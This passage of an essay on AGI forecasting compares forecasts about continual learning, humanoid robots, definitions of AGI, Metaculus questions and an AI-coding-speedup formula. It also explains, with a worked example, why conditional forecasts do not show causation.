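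Patel's view has shifted. In December 2025, he expected the big AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought the human-level version would take another 5 to 10 years. In June 2026, in a second essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described what the end of 2027 might look like. In his scenario, an AI works alongside a user for a week, and if the user gives it a thumbs up, the underlying model absorbs what the AI learned. He wrote that models would by then improve mainly through use rather than through training before release. He was sketching a possibility rather than making a firm prediction, and learning from a weekly thumbs up is less demanding than learning like a person. Still, a year earlier he had found it hard to see how AI could learn on the job within the next few years.

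The most useful disagreement is between Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, because they agree about so much else. In a comment on the June 2025 essay, Kokotajlo put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, while broadly accepting Patel's date for AI that can do taxes. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and then to speed up AI research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would come later in 2028. Ryan Greenblatt also thought AI would probably automate AI research fully before it could match the best human learners on the job. On both views, very capable AI would produce human-like continual learning, which would arrive too late to do much to speed AGI.

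### How the forecasts now due have fared

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left and looks likely to be wrong. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* still found this kind of learning to be a key challenge for agents, and no company is known to have released a leading general-purpose model that changes its own weights through use. Douglas could reply that memory outside the weights has become satisfying enough. Bauschard (2026) writes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that GPT-6 Astra achieved its most striking result, on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, inside software that saved and compressed a long session so that the model could keep track of its progress. This is a real advance in learning within a task, but it is still far from the improvement an editor makes over six months.

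Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also told Patel in 2025 to expect reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, good enough that a user could say "Go do my taxes" and approve only the doubtful expenses. In June 2026 Patel was still asking why computer use had improved so slowly. OpenAI then emphasised computer use at Astra's launch in September, so agents may be getting closer to that forecast. But operating software well is easier than completing a tax return that requires collecting dozens of receipts and getting information from people who don't reply.

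Forecasts about digital work have mostly erred the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions, including his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's forecast) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's forecast) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
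| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like a Millennium Problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, gave some of the slowest forecasts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Stretching Douglas's one-year forecast in the same way gives a date between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, a range that extends to Kokotajlo's date. But Todd derived the rule from abilities that companies were already improving quickly, and it may not hold for an ability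 that needs a new method.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, offers two explanations for the errors. The first is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, but in AI, people who reasoned from one big idea, such as steady returns to scale, have done better. The second is that the forecasts all depended on the general pace of AI progress. AI abilities rise together, so one wrong guess about that pace between 2022 and 2026 would cause dozens of misses, and the errors could easily be in the opposite direction over the next few years.

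Either way, moving every AI forecast date forward by the same amount would be a mistake. The table covers mathematics, programming and sales, and models can practise most easily in the first two. Early evidence suggests that forecasts about learning from work have been too early, though there are only a few and most come from one company.

### Rodney Brooks's dates for robots

Brooks, who argued in 1990 that intelligence has to be built on sensing and moving, is now among the most prominent sceptics about humanoid robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to be near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism.

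Brooks has graded his own predictions every January since 2018 and thinks they have held up well, although he was a little too optimistic overall. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he was confident enough to score that prediction early. He says in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that no robot has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. He also forecast in 2018, with the note "I hope!", that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by 2040.

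He was equally pessimistic about robots that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He had given product dates of 2030 and 2035 for these robots, and now thinks both are at risk because nobody has shown one even in a laboratory. He says humanoid demonstrations take place on something like a film set, with wide walkways and no people. He has experience with robots in real homes, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into them.

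A couple of months later, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes that the robots had never seen, and they finished 56 percent of their chores. This answers part of the objection, but Figure counted towels, toys and beds, which doesn't test whether a robot can climb the stairs or squeeze past a sofa while a child runs by. An outside group could settle this by choosing the homes itself and leaving the residents in them.

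Robot companies and their backers expect much faster progress. Along with his forecast on continual learning, Douglas predicted that robotics would start working "much, much faster than people expect". Investors seem to agree, as investment in humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. *State of AI* had predicted that this money would dry up as companies struggled to find paying uses, and later marked the forecast as wrong.

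Some of this disagreement comes from forecasters giving dates for different events. Brooks says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He says even software typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of use at scale. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, now has a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. A company that says "robots in homes by 2028" may mean a few hundred homes, which Brooks could accept without changing his own dates.

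Slow adoption of robots would not rule out AGI, because one machine in one laboratory could meet even a definition that includes physical work. It would do more to weaken the argument that embodied AI speeds progress, since the cheapest way to collect robot experience is to have customers pay for thousands of working robots. If Brooks is right about deployment, those fleets will still be small in the mid-2030s, and developers will have to keep relying on simulation, video and data they pay for.

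### AGI dates under different definitions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard reports that Brockman thought it not unreasonable to believe the era had begun, and suggested that people might later see Astra as its start. Brockman didn't say that the model had met a definition of AGI. He acknowledged that OpenAI's contracts no longer contain the clause that AGI would have triggered. He described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, so his claim can't be scored as right or wrong.

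The State of AI Report, published by the investor Nathan Benaich in October 2026, is nearly as hard to check. Its ninth and last prediction for the next 12 months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) discusses whether anyone will be able to grade this in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and notes that the report gives no definition, although it usually scores its predictions carefully. The report rated two of its previous ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

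The most careful definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as that person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

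| Source | What counts as AGI | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | Not defined | 2027 (a single prediction, no odds given) |
| Scott Alexander | Smart enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "Next decade or two" |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel definition | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
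| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | Panel definition | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

The Alexander figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which also gives a 25 percent chance by 2027 and 75 percent by 2045. None of the three definitions in the table requires a body. They differ mainly in how reliable and broad the system must be.

The panel's dates assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance. Under that assumption, the experts put even odds at 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). They put the 75 percent point at 2065, and a straight line between the two dates puts overall even odds at about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine typical answers to separate questions. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after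 a system meets the definition if the panel is divided.

These experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In the same survey, they expected the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Forecasting from how much AI speeds up programming

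The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone well short of AGI that it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo expects problems like continual learning to be solved quickly after that.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to estimate the date. Write u for how many times faster programmers work with AI, so that u − 1 is the extra speed. If the extra speed doubles at a steady rate, then:

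Months to go = doubling time × log₂((target u − 1) / (current u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are a current u of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The answer depends heavily on the first of these, which people measure very differently:

| Current speedup | Doubling time | Months to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range METR measured) | 5 months | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 21 |
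| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026) | 3.5 months | 9 |

Counting from July 2026, those rows end in the spring of 2029, 2028 and 2027. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff probably overrate their own tools. Despite these very different starting points, the dates span only two years because the extra speed is assumed to keep doubling, and all three are wrong if the doubling slows.

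Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In the first quarter of 2026 he moved his even-odds date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group thinks events are moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. Its dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it, so they should be earlier than the expert panel's even if both groups agree about the technology.

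### What the gap between Metaculus's questions measures

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two AGI questions that seem suited to measuring what a body adds. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires no robot. According to The Decoder, it requires a single system that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy, including the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam read from a picture. The system must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explain how it works. The stronger question, which has a copy on Manifold, also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

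| Median forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| Mid-2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | 3.2 years |

At the later date, each Metaculus question had around 1,800 forecasters, and neither had resolved. It may be too simple to conclude that physical skill adds about three years to the wait for AGI, down from nearly six.

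That reading has several problems. The stronger question is also harder for reasons unrelated to robots. Manifold's version requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. That test accounts for some of the gap between the forecasts. The weaker question may still be unresolved because it requires playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game that companies have no commercial reason to include in a general model.

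Subtracting the median date for one milestone from the median date for another can also misstate the wait between them. For example, if three futures are equally likely, the weaker milestone might come in 2027, 2028 and 2035, and the stronger one in 2029, 2036 and 2036, respectively. The median dates are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart. But the waits within each future are 2 years, 8 years and 1 year, so the median wait is 2 years.

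Assembling a model car also tests only a small part of physical skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the definition too strict because robotics lags, so a system that already does most remote jobs could fail because it can't assemble the car. It also calls the definition too loose because nothing in the question requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do those jobs. The forecasting site's users also seem unusually keen on AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters given the same definition typically put only a 25 percent chance on AGI by 2048.

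The change in the gap between the forecasts is more informative than its size. Between the two dates, the weaker forecast moved by six weeks and the stronger one by more than two and a half years. Forecasters became much more confident about whatever the stronger question requires beyond the weaker one. Better robots might explain this, or forecasters might expect AI systems that do research to solve robotics soon after the weaker milestone.

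Forecasts on the weaker question also give reason for caution about early dates. The Decoder reported that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, but January 2026 passed without the question being resolved.

### A conditional forecast and why it doesn't show cause

A forecaster could address the claim that continual learning speeds progress toward AGI by giving two AGI dates, one assuming that someone solves continual learning by the end of 2028 and one assuming that nobody does. A large gap between the dates would not necessarily show that the claim is true.

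Suppose AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly over the next few years, and that its pace affects everything. Suppose also that continual learning has no effect on AGI.

| Pace of research | Chance of solving continual learning by 2028 | AGI date, whether solved or not |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 2031 |
| Slow | 20% | 2043 |

The forecaster expects AGI in 2031 if research is going fast and in 2043 if it is going slowly. If continual learning is solved by 2028, there is an 80 percent chance that research is going fast, so the expected date is 0.8 × 2031 + 0.2 × 2043, or about 2033. If it isn't solved by then, the chance is 20 percent and the expected date is about 2041. The forecaster reports a gap of just over seven years before rounding, all of it because solving continual learning is a sign of fast research.

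If continual learning does bring AGI forward by two years at either pace of research, the gap grows to about nine years. Someone who sees only the two conditional dates can't tell that continual learning accounts for just two of those years. To find its effect, the forecaster has to hold the pace of research fixed and compare the dates within each row.

Astral Codex Ten uses elections to illustrate the same trap. A party may be more likely to win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it. AI forecasters might help, since they can work through many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people to forecast. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think that AI is still worse at conditional questions than the best humans. The institute is testing this with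 Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with real events.

Progress toward AGI can also lead to continual learning, rather than the other way around. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI that is nearly general solves continual learning, so the two arrive together. Forecasts can also differ because of how AGI is defined. For example, no system can get full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test without long-term memory storage.

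Alexander comes close to a conditional forecast in Astral Codex Ten. He lists a bottleneck in continuous learning and memory that makeshift notes can't get around among the reasons AGI might come later than 2034. This is a causal claim, but he doesn't quantify it.

### Investment as a forecast

Spending by investors and governments also reflects their forecasts, and China's spending comes closest to a bet that embodied AI learning continuously across many domains would speed progress toward AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study by a Georgetown University research centre, reports that many scientists and major companies in the United States and Europe regard large language models as the most promising route to AGI. China is pursuing several routes. Its national and local policies support embodied AI, and coastal cities and provinces have large innovation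 centres linked to top universities and technology firms.

The Chinese programme aims both to reach AGI and to make the country richer by putting AI into its economy. Better factory robots would repay much of the cost even if giving AI a body contributed nothing to general intelligence, so the spending is weak evidence of how likely officials think the programme is to achieve AGI. Hannas and colleagues advise the United States and its allies to monitor China's progress, test its claims, and consider approaches beyond larger language models. That seems a sensible precaution however likely the programme is to succeed.

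New laboratories such as Oak Lab are betting more exclusively on continual learning. Another, Engram, says on its website that its models "are always training". One of its founders, Jessy Lin, led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin says that models are now held back by their understanding of new and changing contexts, such as a particular job, more than by raw intelligence. Engram could be right about that and earn a lot of money by making existing models more useful to customers. Whether this would also bring AGI closer depends on whether what a model learns in one job helps it in others.

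Venture investment is poor evidence of what investors think is likely, because a rare success pays for many failures:

Break-even chance = amount invested / value of the stake if the company succeeds

Trajectory, the retraining start-up, raised $45 million. Suppose, for illustration, that its investors' stake would be worth $4.5 billion in the best case. They would then need only a 1 percent chance of success to break even on average. A doubling of investment in humanoids could likewise mean that investors became twice as confident, or that they raised their estimate of the chance of a huge payoff from 1 percent to 2.

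### Definitions, facts and judgements about difficulty

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same information about every model, because the forecasters use different standards. Brockman and the expert panel could accept the same description of GPT-6 Astra and still be more than 20 years apart, because the panel requires a system to beat top professionals in every desk occupation, while Brockman requires only that an era has begun. Douglas's "satisfying" and Patel's "as a human" are also different standards. Forecasts would be more useful if forecasters specified whether they count notes and long context as continual learning, and whether they consider a robot part of AGI.

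Other disagreements are about facts that someone could check. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers run from 1.04 times at the bottom of METR's range to 4 times in Anthropic's survey, and a controlled study on current models would narrow that gap. Brooks says nobody has shown a robot getting around ordinary homes, while Figure says its robots do chores in them. Companies have data on how much their models gain from a month of real use compared with a month of ordinary training, and they could publish it, but they have a commercial reason to keep it private.

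The remaining disagreement is about how hard the unsolved problems are, and it accounts for most of the difference between forecasts by people who know the field well. Amodei and Sutskever both have access to unpublished research, but Amodei thinks continual learning is easier than it looks, while Sutskever sees a fundamental weakness in how models generalise. After watching robotics for 50 years, Brooks thinks human-like robot hands are more than a decade away. Kokotajlo expects AI to do the hard parts of research itself, so he expects the other problems to be solved sooner.

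Developments by the end of 2027 will help show which view is more accurate. If models are improving mainly through use by then, as Patel imagines, and people still direct most AI research, continual learning will have arrived early enough to speed up later progress. If AI is running the research and its weights still change only in scheduled training runs, Kokotajlo's order of events will look more likely.
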